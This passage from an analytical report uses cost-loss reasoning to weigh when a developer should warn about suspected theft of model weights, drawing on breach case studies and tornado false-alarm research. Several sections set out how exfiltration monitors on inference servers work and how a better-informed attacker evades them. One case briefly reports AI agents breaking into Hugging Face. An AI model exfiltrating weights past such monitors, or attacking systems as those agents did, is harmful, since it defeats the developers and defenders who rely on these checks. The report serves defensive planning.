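Weather forecasters use a version called the cost-loss model, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed in 1969. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, illustrate it with the organiser of an outdoor event, who can cancel at a cost C or go ahead and risk a larger loss L if the weather is bad. She should cancel when the chance of bad weather is above C / L. This threshold is consistent with Tarn's formula. L is the whole loss, but an organiser who cancels before a storm still pays C, so cancelling saves her only L − C. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) make the same subtraction in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. Substituting L − C for B in Tarn's formula gives C / L.

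A utility that can avoid a $10 million loss by spending $1 million should therefore act whenever the chance of that loss is above 10%. The weather version assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss and costs the same whether or not the storm comes. Tarn needs the more general formula, because a warning would prevent only some of the harm from a stolen model, and a false alarm damages Tarn's credibility in a way that a correct one doesn't.

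*The threshold model revisited* describes a similar threshold in medicine. In Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, it is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning forecasting system, puts typical cost-loss ratios for severe weather at roughly 0.01 to 0.2, so people should act once its probability reaches a threshold between about 1% and 20%. The threshold for the theft of a dangerous model may be similarly low, since some precautions are easy to take and the losses could be very large, but nobody has measured the ratio.

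### A private notice and a public warning

Tarn could warn a few organisations in confidence or warn everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a private notice to a government agency and the cloud provider would waste $0.5 million of staff time if the alarm were false. If the theft were real, the notice would be worth $200 million, because the recipients might find the stolen copy or prepare quietly. A false public warning would cost $100 million, because thousands of organisations would pay for precautions. If the theft were real, the public warning would be worth $600 million.

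| Choice | Cost if there was no theft | Net benefit if the theft is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice instead of silence | $0.5 million | $200 million | 0.25% |
| Public warning instead of silence | $100 million | $600 million | 14% |
| Public warning instead of a private notice | $99.5 million more | $400 million more | 20% |

Tarn should use the last row to decide whether to go public. Since it could send the private notice anyway, it should count only what publicity adds, which gives a threshold of 99.5 / 499.5, or about 20%. At a 17% chance of theft, a public warning is worth $19 million on average, so it is better than silence. But the private notice alone is worth about $34 million, so Tarn should send only the private notice.

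Nobody can tell a 0.25% chance of theft from a 0.1% chance, so in practice a 0.25% threshold means sending a private notice whenever there is a specific sign of theft. Routine alerts still wouldn't qualify. If one registry alert in 10,000 came from a real theft, an ordinary alert would mean a 0.01% chance of theft, far below the threshold. How much a particular alarm should change the estimate depends on how common thefts are, but once Tarn had discovered the hijacked session on day 1, it would have been hard to argue that the chance of theft was still below 0.25%.

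Staff may also misjudge how much evidence to require. Landy uses the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence, but missing one would be a disaster, which is a reason to act on weak evidence. He cites research suggesting that people choose badly when one possibility is much more common than the other. Tarn should therefore write down its thresholds before an incident instead of leaving them to whoever is on duty.

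Tarn won't know B and C precisely either. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) handles unknown costs by calculating the value of a forecast over a range of cost-loss ratios instead of assuming one. Tarn can do something similar. If the private notice were worth only $20 million in a real theft, a tenth of the original guess, its threshold would rise to only about 2.4%. The threshold for a public warning is much more sensitive to the estimated benefit. If publicity added $100 million of benefit instead of $400 million, the threshold would be 50%, and if it added $1.6 billion, the threshold would be 6%. Rough guesses are therefore good enough to justify a private notice, but deciding on a public warning requires more precise figures, which nobody has.

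### What waiting is worth

Tarn can also investigate before it decides. Suppose there is a 10% chance of theft, a false alarm would cost $10 million, and warning of a real theft would be worth $200 million. The threshold is just under 5%, so if Tarn had to warn today or never, it should warn today. But suppose an inquiry would have an even chance of clearing a false suspicion. The suspicion has a 90% chance of being false, so waiting saves an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $4.5 million.

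But waiting to warn gives the thief more time. If each day of silence after a real theft costs $5 million, a day's wait costs $0.5 million on average, because there is only a 10% chance that the theft is real. An inquiry is then worthwhile if it takes no more than nine days. If each day of silence after a real theft costs $50 million, a day's wait costs $5 million on average, which is more than the inquiry could save, so Tarn should warn at once and investigate afterwards.

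Waiting becomes harder to justify as the evidence of theft gets stronger. At a 50% chance of theft, the same inquiry would save an expected $2.5 million. Each day of delay would cost $5 million if the weights had been stolen, or an expected $2.5 million, so Tarn could justify waiting only one day instead of nine. A developer that responds to stronger evidence by investigating until it is sure may therefore be delaying a warning it should give sooner.

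*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes a similar boundary for doctors, the probability of disease at which they are indifferent between running another test and treating the patient immediately. For a three-day inquiry at $5 million a day, Tarn's boundary would be 25%. It should investigate first if the probability of theft is below 25%, and warn immediately if it is higher.

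These calculations assume that the inquiry never dismisses a real theft. If it dismissed one real theft in twenty, waiting would cost another $1 million on average (0.1 × 0.05 × $200 million), and the longest worthwhile inquiry would fall from nine days to about seven.

Jewson and colleagues extended the weather model to cover this kind of choice. Their organiser can cancel Saturday's event on Thursday or wait for Friday's forecast, but cancelling on Friday costs more. Suppose cancelling costs $2,000 on Thursday and $5,000 on Friday, and bad weather during the event would cost $10,000. On Thursday she thinks there is a 40% chance that Friday's forecast will make her cancel. If it doesn't, she thinks there will still be a 10% chance of bad weather. Waiting would cost her an average of $2,600, made up of $2,000 for late cancellations (0.4 × $5,000) and $600 for bad weather (0.6 × 0.1 × $10,000),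 so she should cancel on Thursday for $2,000. If cancelling cost the same on both days, she should always wait for the better forecast.

For Tarn, a warning costs about the same whenever it is sent but does less good the later it arrives, so Tarn faces the same pressure to act early. Like the organiser, Tarn has to estimate what it is likely to learn as well as how likely the theft is. When Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real forecasts, it led to better decisions overall than simpler strategies, although the best of those strategies beat it at some settings. But weather forecasters have long records of how much their forecasts change from one day to the next, and Tarn has no such record for investigations of stolen weights.

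Taggart and colleagues give another reason for some caution about early warnings. They expect that weather services will often want a higher threshold for unusually early warnings, so that they retract fewer of them. If its network records were due in a few hours, Tarn might reasonably hold a borderline notice until they arrived.

### What each position takes for granted

Anyone who chooses a threshold also chooses, knowingly or not, a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a true warning. Taggart and colleagues observe that weather agencies less often choose this ratio explicitly, and show how to estimate it for an existing service. Solving the formula for the ratio gives the value implied by each of the four positions. The thresholds used here are examples, because none of the positions has an agreed number.

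| Position | Example threshold | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for confirmation | 95% | A false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a true warning does good |
| Warn on reasonable belief | 40% to 50% | A false alarm does between two-thirds as much harm and equal harm |
| Warn on suspicion | 5% | A true warning does 19 times as much good as a false alarm does harm |
| Graded notification | 20%, then 55%, then 95% | Each wider warning adds less good for the harm it risks |

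A mistaken confidential call to the FBI seems unlikely to do 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The ratio is more plausible for a public request that thousands of hospitals replace their old control systems. But a supporter of waiting could accept a much lower ratio and argue that investigators will usually get a clear answer before the delay does much damage. They should be willing to name a date by which that answer will come, since Tarn investigated for 80 days without getting one.

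Reasonable belief has a different weakness in that it requires equally strong evidence whether the stolen model can break into hospital networks or only write advertisements. Under the formula, the more harm a warning could prevent, the less evidence a developer needs before sending it. Courts would struggle to check a company's own estimate of B, which is a good reason to keep reasonable belief as the legal standard, though a developer can still warn earlier than the law requires.

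A ratio of 19 to 1 is plausible for a warning on suspicion mainly when the developer sends the notice confidentially or asks recipients to do very little. With graded notification, the developer must estimate the extra cost and benefit of each step. Taggart and colleagues advise public weather services to use the same probability threshold for every tier of a warning, and to consider separate warning products if they need different thresholds. Those tiers describe how severe the weather will be, whereas Tarn sends different requests to different people at each step, so Tarn's notices are closer to separate products.

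### When the costs fall on someone else

So far B and C have included everybody's costs and benefits, but a developer deciding alone may count only its own. Suppose Tarn would bear $40 million of the $99.5 million that publicity adds to the cost of a false alarm, through lost customers and a damaged reputation. Suppose also that it would get only $10 million of the $400 million in extra benefit from warning of a real theft. Its own threshold for going public would then be 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%, while society's is 20%. If the chance of theft were between 20% and 80%, Tarn would keep quiet even though the public would be better off with a warning.

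The gap could be even wider, because customers would also learn from a true warning that Tarn has lost control of its best model. If that hurt Tarn more than the warning helped it, its own B would be negative, and Tarn would have no selfish reason to go public, however strong the evidence.

Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is almost entirely voluntary, yet companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They propose protecting companies' confidential information and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. These measures lower the developer's share of C. Governments can also raise the cost of staying silent. If Tarn were certain to pay a $150 million penalty for staying silent about a real theft, its own benefit from warning would rise from $10 million to $160 million, and its threshold would fall to 20%, the same as society's.

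A penalty is rarely certain, though. If silence were discovered only half the time, the penalty would have to be $300 million to have the same effect. In a case like Tarn's, where nobody ever confirms the theft, a penalty for hiding a proven theft would never apply. Penalising a developer for ignoring the evidence it had, as a reasonable-belief law can, would work better. Too large a penalty would also do harm. If a $1 billion penalty were certain, Tarn would go public when the chance of theft was about 4%, and hospitals would spend money responding to warnings that left society worse off.

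Regulators could also distort the threshold by grading developers on their warnings, since a developer could keep a perfect record on false alarms by never warning anyone. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year for its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events, with no more than 40% of warnings being false alarms. Taggart and colleagues at the Bureau show that if forecasters are comfortably meeting the first target near the end of the year but missing the second, their best way to meet both is to warn only when they are nearly certain.

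Defenders' costs also differ. *Predictability and economic value* explains that a forecast's value depends partly on each user's cost-loss ratio, so one score can't show how useful it will be to everyone. The utility that could spend $1 million to avoid a $10 million loss should act on a 35% warning, but a hospital that would have to spend the same amount to avoid a $2 million loss should not, because its threshold is 50%. Tarn can't know these figures for every recipient, which is a good reason to give recipients the probability and let them apply their own thresholds.

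### Repeated alarms

A false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next warning. The formula can include this effect by adding the expected loss to C, but researchers have to measure how large the effect is. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real theft later, and a public warning of it would be worth $600 million. If a false alarm now would halve the value of that warning, it would add $90 million to C, and Tarn's threshold for going public would rise from 20% to 32%. If it would reduce the value by only 5%, the threshold would rise to just 21%.

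If the next warning comes from a different developer, a false alarm by Tarn could lead people to take that warning less seriously, without harming Tarn. That gives Tarn a reason to go public too readily. It partly offsets Tarn's reasons for keeping quiet, though probably not by much if going public would lose the company tens of millions of dollars.

People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about when Tarn should warn if they differ on what an inquiry would reveal, what false alarms cost, or what delay costs. In the example of the nine-day inquiry, if investigators could clear only a tenth of false suspicions instead of half, the longest justified wait would be less than two days. If a false alarm cost $20 million instead of $10 million, it would be eighteen days. If defenders could use a warning only in the first week after a theft, a nine-day inquiry would finish too late to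 help them.

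## How much forensic evidence can settle, and how soon

Waiting nine days for an inquiry makes sense only if investigators are likely to find something. Some records can settle a question within hours, while others stay ambiguous no matter how long anyone studies them. Tarn investigated for 80 days but learned nothing new after day 19.

### The evidence, ranked

A clue is strong evidence of theft if it is common after thefts and rare otherwise. The table lists the strongest clues first. Its times are rough estimates that assume competent investigators and helpful suppliers.

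| Evidence | What it can show | Explanation if nobody stole the weights | Time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy on offer | That the weights left, if the files match | A fraudster with nothing to sell | Hours with a sample of the files, otherwise perhaps never |
| Weight files on an employee's own device | That a copy left the company's control | Careless but honest work at home | Days, or indefinitely if the device is encrypted |
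| Outbound traffic as large as the weights | That a copy could have left | Backups, or a move between data centres | Days for the developer's records, weeks for a cloud provider's |
| An archive of the weights on a staging server | That someone prepared to move them | An engineer installing the model on new machines | A day or two |
| Access logs | That an account opened the files | A scheduled job or a routine test | Hours to days |
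| A rival model that behaves the same way | That the two models have something in common | Distillation, or similar training data | Months, perhaps never |
| Missing logs | Very little | A full disk, or a policy of deleting old logs | Often never |

If someone offers Tarn's model for sale and supplies a few of the files, Tarn can compare them with its own in minutes. An exact match would confirm the theft, unless a business partner lawfully held a copy. If the seller had trained the model further, its weights would probably still be close enough to Tarn's to show their origin.

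A rival model whose answers resemble those of the developer's model is much weaker evidence of theft, because distillation produces the same resemblance. US agencies say that by mid-2026 the Chinese company Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security. A model trained that way could sound like Claude even if nobody had copied Claude's weights. Investigators would need to examine the rival's weights to determine whether theft had occurred, and the rival has little reason to hand them over.

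Investigators can also set bait. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and test login details, then watched for anyone who tried to use them. Someone repeatedly opened links sent to the Chinese company MiniMax two to three days later, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. MiniMax replied that its security system collects links and automatically opens some to check for threats. That could explain many of the visits, but it is a less obvious explanation for one link that appeared weeks later in a workplace chat, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

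Tarn could leave a fake password beside its weight files in the same way. If someone tried to use it, and Tarn had ruled out its own security software as the source, Tarn would have good reason to think the contents of that folder had leaked.

Weight files on an employee's laptop would show that a copy had left Tarn's control, whatever his reasons. An employee's access logs reveal less, because opening files is part of the job. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. A court filing alleges that the engineer charged over the hidden recorder also used a staff AI tool to look up internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. In a log, such searches could look like ordinary work. A log entry that shows someone opening the weights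 is more informative when the company gives fewer people access to them.

When the intruder is an outsider, access logs can be quite informative. In 2026 the start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's systems under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off Cathedral's access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The company said Cathedral had reached some sales, human resources and IT systems but not the model weights. A thief would not have reported the break-in, and Anthropic said even Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done.

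Other companies have taken longer to work out what an intruder reached. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. A later investigation found that the intruders had reached payment information and, in some cases, partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). UNN reports access to those models but not whether anyone copied them.

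An intruder reached Fireworks' development machines in a second incident on 24 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Notion, a customer, heard of an incident on 2 November. Fireworks did not tell Notion until 6 November that the intruders "may have accessed" customer data.

### Comparing the traffic with the model

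Outbound traffic is the most direct evidence of whether the weights left, and it is better at ruling out theft than at proving it. That is why the billing records in Tarn's third notice were enough to withdraw the warning. A large transfer is weaker evidence of theft because AI companies routinely send out so much data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that companies serving models to customers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres.

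How fast the weights leave also affects what an inquiry can achieve. *Verifying LLM Inference* distinguishes three speeds. A thief who controls thousands of servers might take a small piece from each and finish before anyone could intervene. A leak that lasts days or weeks gives staff a chance to stop it. If a leak takes months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

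The paper proposes checks on a model's answers that would slow down a thief who was sending the weights out in those answers. For a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out about that much data each day, it estimates that the checks would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. If Tarn caught such a leak early, it could stop the thief before he had a complete copy, so it should shut down the server as soon as it has good grounds for suspicion and investigate afterwards.

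### What an alarm can promise

A server that answers customers has to keep sending data out, so researchers have looked for ways to tell whether its answers also carry hidden data. One method is to have a second, trusted computer repeat the requests and compare the results. However, two computers running the same model can round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a study from October 2026, these harmless differences produced at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of responses, depending on the model, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless.

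The researchers designed a monitor to detect mismatches that noise is unlikely to explain. They first measured how often such mismatches occur in harmless responses. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises when these mismatches become more common than in the harmless responses. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

That number comes from a result in probability theory called Ville's inequality. As long as the traffic is harmless, the score behaves like the money of a gambler playing games that are fair or slightly unfavourable to him. If he starts with $1 and can't go into debt, his chance of reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long he plays. The researchers allowed another 0.5% for the chance that their initial measurements were misleading. The probability of any false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the monitor runs for years. By comparison,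 an alarm with a 1% chance of going off by mistake each day has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once a year.

The 1% limit holds only if the customers' requests, the model, the hardware and the software stay much as they were during the initial measurements. A software update or a new type of customer could cause more false alarms than the limit allows. The server must also have been free of intruders during those measurements. If a thief was already using it, the monitor would treat the thief's activity as normal.

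The researchers tested the monitor on four open-weight models against simulated attackers. They created 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each model and type of attack. One attacker knew relatively little about how the checking worked, and the monitor caught that attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. The monitor never raised an alarm on harmless traffic.

It did less well against a better-informed attacker. On two of the models it caught the faster leaks but missed some slower ones within 250 responses, and it caught almost nothing on the other two. The researchers note that leaks this slow could still give away small secrets, although stealing a whole model would take much longer.

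A simpler rule, based on the earlier paper, raised an alarm at the first word that the paper's method classed as dangerous. When tested, it raised false alarms in at least 98% of the harmless streams and missed the less informed attacker entirely. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier paper left each developer to decide how to combine suspicious words into an alarm.

The researchers drew all 1,000 streams in each test from the same 250 responses, so the streams are not 1,000 independent trials. The models were also fairly small, and a different model might produce more or less noise. Above all, the study measured how well an alarm works against attacks the researchers staged, so it can't be used to estimate how often real thieves try to steal weights.

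Even a correct alarm may have nothing to do with theft. *Verifying LLM Inference* notes that its checks also detect ordinary bugs, since a faulty server gives wrong answers too. The paper presents this as a benefit because the same equipment can help engineers find faults. But a developer would have to rule out a bug before treating an alarm as a suspected theft.

### From an alarm to a probability

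The probability that an alarm indicates a theft depends on the base rate (how common theft is among the monitored cases) as well as the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore does not mean that an alarm is 99% likely to indicate a theft.

Suppose developers monitor 100,000 servers and thieves are using 100 of them to steal weights, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the alarm detects every theft but goes off by mistake for 1% of the other servers. It will go off for all 100 servers the thieves are using and for 999 of the other 99,900. Only 100 of those 1,099 alarms are real, so the chance of theft after an alarm is about 9%.

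Nobody knows the real base rate, and the chance of theft after an alarm depends heavily on it. For the same alarm, that chance would be about 50% if thieves were using 1 server in 100, but about 1% if they were using 1 in 10,000. A developer whose only evidence is an alarm should therefore give a wide range for its estimate and say that its confidence is low.

A 9% chance of theft is far above the 0.25% that justified a private notice in the earlier example, but below the 20% that justified going public. More evidence could quickly raise that chance. Suppose staff then find that a stranger has been logged in to the server, and that this is 20 times as common in real thefts as in false alarms. This multiplies the odds of theft by 20, from about 1 to 10 after the alarm to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

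This works only if the new clue is independent of the old one. If a software bug set off the first alarm, the same bug will probably set off a second, so two alarms from one monitor may be hardly better than one. A login record from a different system is much more useful.

The same check works on Tarn's own estimates. On day 19, Tarn raised its estimate of the chance of theft from 50% to 75%, which moves the odds from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 1. So it treated the second cloud account as three times as likely if the weights had been stolen as if they hadn't. That ratio may be reasonable even for an account opened with a stolen card, because everyone already agreed that there had been an intruder. If he hadn't taken the weights, he might have used the account to take something smaller, or lost his connection partway through.

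### How long intruders go unnoticed

Tarn was lucky that its monitor flagged the intruder on the first night. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report from Google's security firm Mandiant, found that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers.

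Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise to intruders who hide in routers and other network-edge equipment, which typically lacks standard monitoring. The true times may be longer, since the figures exclude intruders nobody has found. But the figures cover all kinds of organisation, and AI developers may watch their networks more closely than most.

A spy could copy Tarn's model in a few hours, so one who went unnoticed for 122 days could have finished months before Tarn began to investigate. Even if Tarn sent its warning within a day of the first alert, the warning might come four months after the theft.

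The records may also have disappeared by then. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, but the median time to discover espionage is 122 days. In at least half of those cases, such an organisation would have deleted its records of the break-in before discovering it. Kutscher describes intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware family who stayed for nearly 400 days. The affected devices also have little storage, so investigators may find few traces even if they arrive early.

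A missing log is usually weak evidence of anything. It is more informative if the logs on neighbouring machines are intact, or if someone deleted it by hand. Another company's records, such as a cloud provider's bills, sometimes fill the gap.

The first sign of trouble may also come from outside the organisation. Organisations detected the problem themselves first in 52% of Mandiant's cases. In the rest, someone else noticed first, as also happened to Microsoft in 2023.

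### The key that Microsoft lost

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in, and could use it to forge login credentials for other people's mailboxes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the investigation in detail.

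The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. One of its alerts, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal. The department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The department had the alert only because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that included the necessary log.

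By the end of 27 June, Microsoft was highly confident that someone had stolen the key. To find out how, its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it to an attacker with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft assigned a team to each one. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

In September 2023 Microsoft said that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails, during an earlier break-in in 2021. Soon afterwards the company realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November, but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024.

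Microsoft said a similar theory remained its "leading hypothesis", according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). A more recent BTW Media account still describes the route as unknown in the public record.

Missing records also made it hard to say when the hackers began reading email. Microsoft traced the intrusion back to 15 May, but it normally kept logs for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion might have started earlier.

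Microsoft at least learned that its key had been stolen, because the hackers had to use it on Microsoft's own servers, and the company could then cancel it. A thief can use Tarn's weights elsewhere, and Tarn can't cancel them. But a signing key is tiny and can leave a network almost invisibly, while a transfer of terabytes of weights usually shows up in traffic records, if anyone has kept them. Tarn is therefore more likely than Microsoft to learn how a thief got in, but less likely to learn for certain that the theft succeeded.

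### When waiting buys knowledge

Even a well-equipped investigation takes weeks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face around 11 July 2026, and by 16 July Hugging Face had worked out much of what the intruder did, partly with its own AI tools. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July, an update on 29 July and its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Outside investigators helped OpenAI, and because the agents were its own, it also had evidence from the attacker's side, which a developer whose weights may have been stolen by a spy agency would lack.

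Hugging Face also had to correct its early findings. On 29 July it clarified that the agent had not compromised Modal, a cloud company, according to Fortune (2026). The agent had come in through an entry point that one of Modal's customers had left unprotected. Two weeks of extra work had cleared Modal, but the correction made little difference to whether Hugging Face's users should replace their access tokens.

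Tarn should therefore wait only for a specific record that it knows exists, that it expects by a known date, and that it would expect to look different if the weights had been taken. Waiting a few days for the registry's records was justified because they would show which files the intruder had opened. Waiting another two days for the network records was also justified, even though they turned out to be ambiguous, because they might have shown that almost nothing had left the staging server.

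The cloud provider's reply was harder to plan around because Tarn could not be sure when it would come, though it was likely to be the most useful evidence. A developer in that position should set a date after which it will decide without the missing record. After day 19, Tarn had no more records of this kind to wait for.

The record must also be able to change the decision. Suppose Tarn would warn hospitals if it put the chance of theft above 20%, and its current estimate is 50%. If even the most reassuring result it could expect from the next logs would lower that estimate only to 30%, it should send the warning now and read the logs afterwards.

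Evidence can disappear, so on day 1 Tarn should copy its own records and ask its suppliers to preserve theirs, whether or not it has decided to warn anyone. It can then keep investigating after it sends a warning. Microsoft began notifying organisations around 19 June 2023, a week before it discovered that the hackers were using its key. Nine months later, it was still investigating how they had obtained it.

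## What false alarms cost

A developer that warns people before its investigation is finished will sometimes be wrong, and much of the harm will fall on others. Defenders will have spent time and money on precautions they didn't need, and may respond less readily to the next warning. The developer may lose customers. Governments or investors may also react drastically to a theft that never happened. A developer can reduce some of these harms by changing how it warns people, but a single change rarely reduces all of them.

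### Work that defenders did for nothing

Suppose 1,000 hospitals and utilities each respond to Tarn's day 19 notice by paying someone $1,000 a night to keep watch. If Tarn withdraws the notice on day 30, they will have spent $11 million responding to a theft that never happened. If Tarn doesn't withdraw it and they continue for the full 30 days, they will have spent $30 million.

The cheap precautions, such as early updates and backup tests, are useful even if nobody stole anything. But the overtime bill doesn't include the things staff sometimes break when they install updates in a hurry, or the other security work people don't do while they spend a week on Tarn's warning.

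Warnings that take little of each person's time can still be expensive in total. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. The total includes correct warnings, but most were false alarms. In those years the National Weather Service warned whole counties, although a tornado usually hits only a small part of one. In 2007 it began drawing each warning around the storm instead. A developer can narrow its warnings in a similar way if it knows what the stolen model is good at. If the model finds flaws in hospital software, for example, the developer can warn hospitals without leading water companies to pay for night shifts.

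### Tornadoes and the boy who cried wolf

Tornado warnings are also useful for testing whether false alarms make people less willing to act. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and this share, which researchers call the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. The study accounted for the strength of each tornado, how often tornadoes struck the area, and how much notice people had. When the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as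 longer notice prevented, so forecasters could not expect to reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings or fewer.

Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people about what they had done when their counties had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They reached people within a month of the event, while they could still remember it. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action.

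But people in those counties did not perceive more false alarms than people elsewhere did. This is puzzling because the usual explanation is that residents notice the false alarms and stop believing the warnings. Residents may learn from experience without being able to estimate how often false alarms occur, or something else about those counties may make people less likely to take shelter.

Ripberger and colleagues (2015) asked people in a large regional survey how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the Weather Service, and what they would do if they received a warning. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. The tornado in the survey was imaginary, so the answers may not match what people would really do. Both missed tornadoes and false alarms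 damaged trust, so a warning service cannot protect its reputation simply by warning less often.

Weather Service forecasters raised their threshold for tornado warnings, which reduced false alarms but led them to miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in the change.

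The strongest evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which matched four surveys from 2016, with 4,162 participants in twelve southeastern states, to five years of county warning records. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Participants who believed false alarms were common were more likely to have acted. The researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown.

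However, the average false alarm ratio in their sample was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. A survey in which nearly everyone has heard many false alarms can't show how people would behave if warnings were usually right. The research as a whole is mixed, but it probably supports a modest cry-wolf effect for tornadoes. It gives little reason to expect that a single false alarm would halve the value of the next warning, the assumption that raised Tarn's threshold for going public from 20% to 32%.

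### Would professionals stop listening?

A hospital's security team is paid to respond to warnings, unlike a family deciding whether to go down to the basement. The team might receive a notice about stolen model weights once in several years, while tornado warnings come often enough for people to form habits. Trainor and colleagues also note that the Weather Service has no official way to tell the public that a warning was false, or why. Tarn would explain that its warning was false, and why, when it withdrew the notice.

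These differences suggest that one false alarm from Tarn would do less damage than a false tornado warning, but other differences suggest it would do more. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, while Tarn may ask for weeks of night shifts, and a manager who had to fund them will remember the false alarm. Security teams also receive warnings from many other sources, and if they have learned to skim those, they may skim Tarn's too.

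Professionals may also disagree with Tarn about what counts as a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, and most said it was any weather event that did not happen as predicted. Some thought a warning was false if their own property had not been at risk. A hospital that paid for a month of night shifts and saw no attack could reasonably call the warning false, even if a spy agency had stolen the model and was using it against someone else. Tarn could therefore get a reputation for false alarms even if every theft it warned about had happened.

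Some evidence comes from tasks that look more like a professional's job. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought each one was to be real. They also cite LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in which volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer aid gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, although a very high rate led to worse decisions. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

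The volunteers were not road managers, and they learned each morning whether they had been right, while the people Tarn warns might never find out. Still, the experiment gives a developer a reason to state a probability, even if it cares only about keeping its readers' attention. Security staff can also be more patient than the fable suggests. The State Department's staff followed up the "Big Yellow Taxi" alert even though it had raised false alarms before. However, that case is famous because the alert was right, and alerts that tired staff correctly ignored are rarely written up.

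### What happens when banks report every suspicion

A developer can also send too many confidential reports to the government. American banks have done this for decades when reporting suspected money laundering. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It usually has 30 days to file, and it may not tell the customer.

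Banks and other financial businesses sent the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. A bank can be fined for failing to report a launderer, but the law protects it from lawsuits by customers it reports. It is therefore safest for a bank to report anything that a regulator might later call suspicious.

Official reviews have not established what share of the reports anyone uses. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used bank secrecy reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That is a share of staff, not of reports, and it includes use of routine reports of large cash payments. In 2022 the GAO called on the Justice Department to improve its statistics on how its agencies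 use the reports. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found in a 2018 survey that law enforcement had followed up with banks on about 4% of their suspicious activity reports. Actual use is probably higher, since investigators can find a report in the database without calling the bank.

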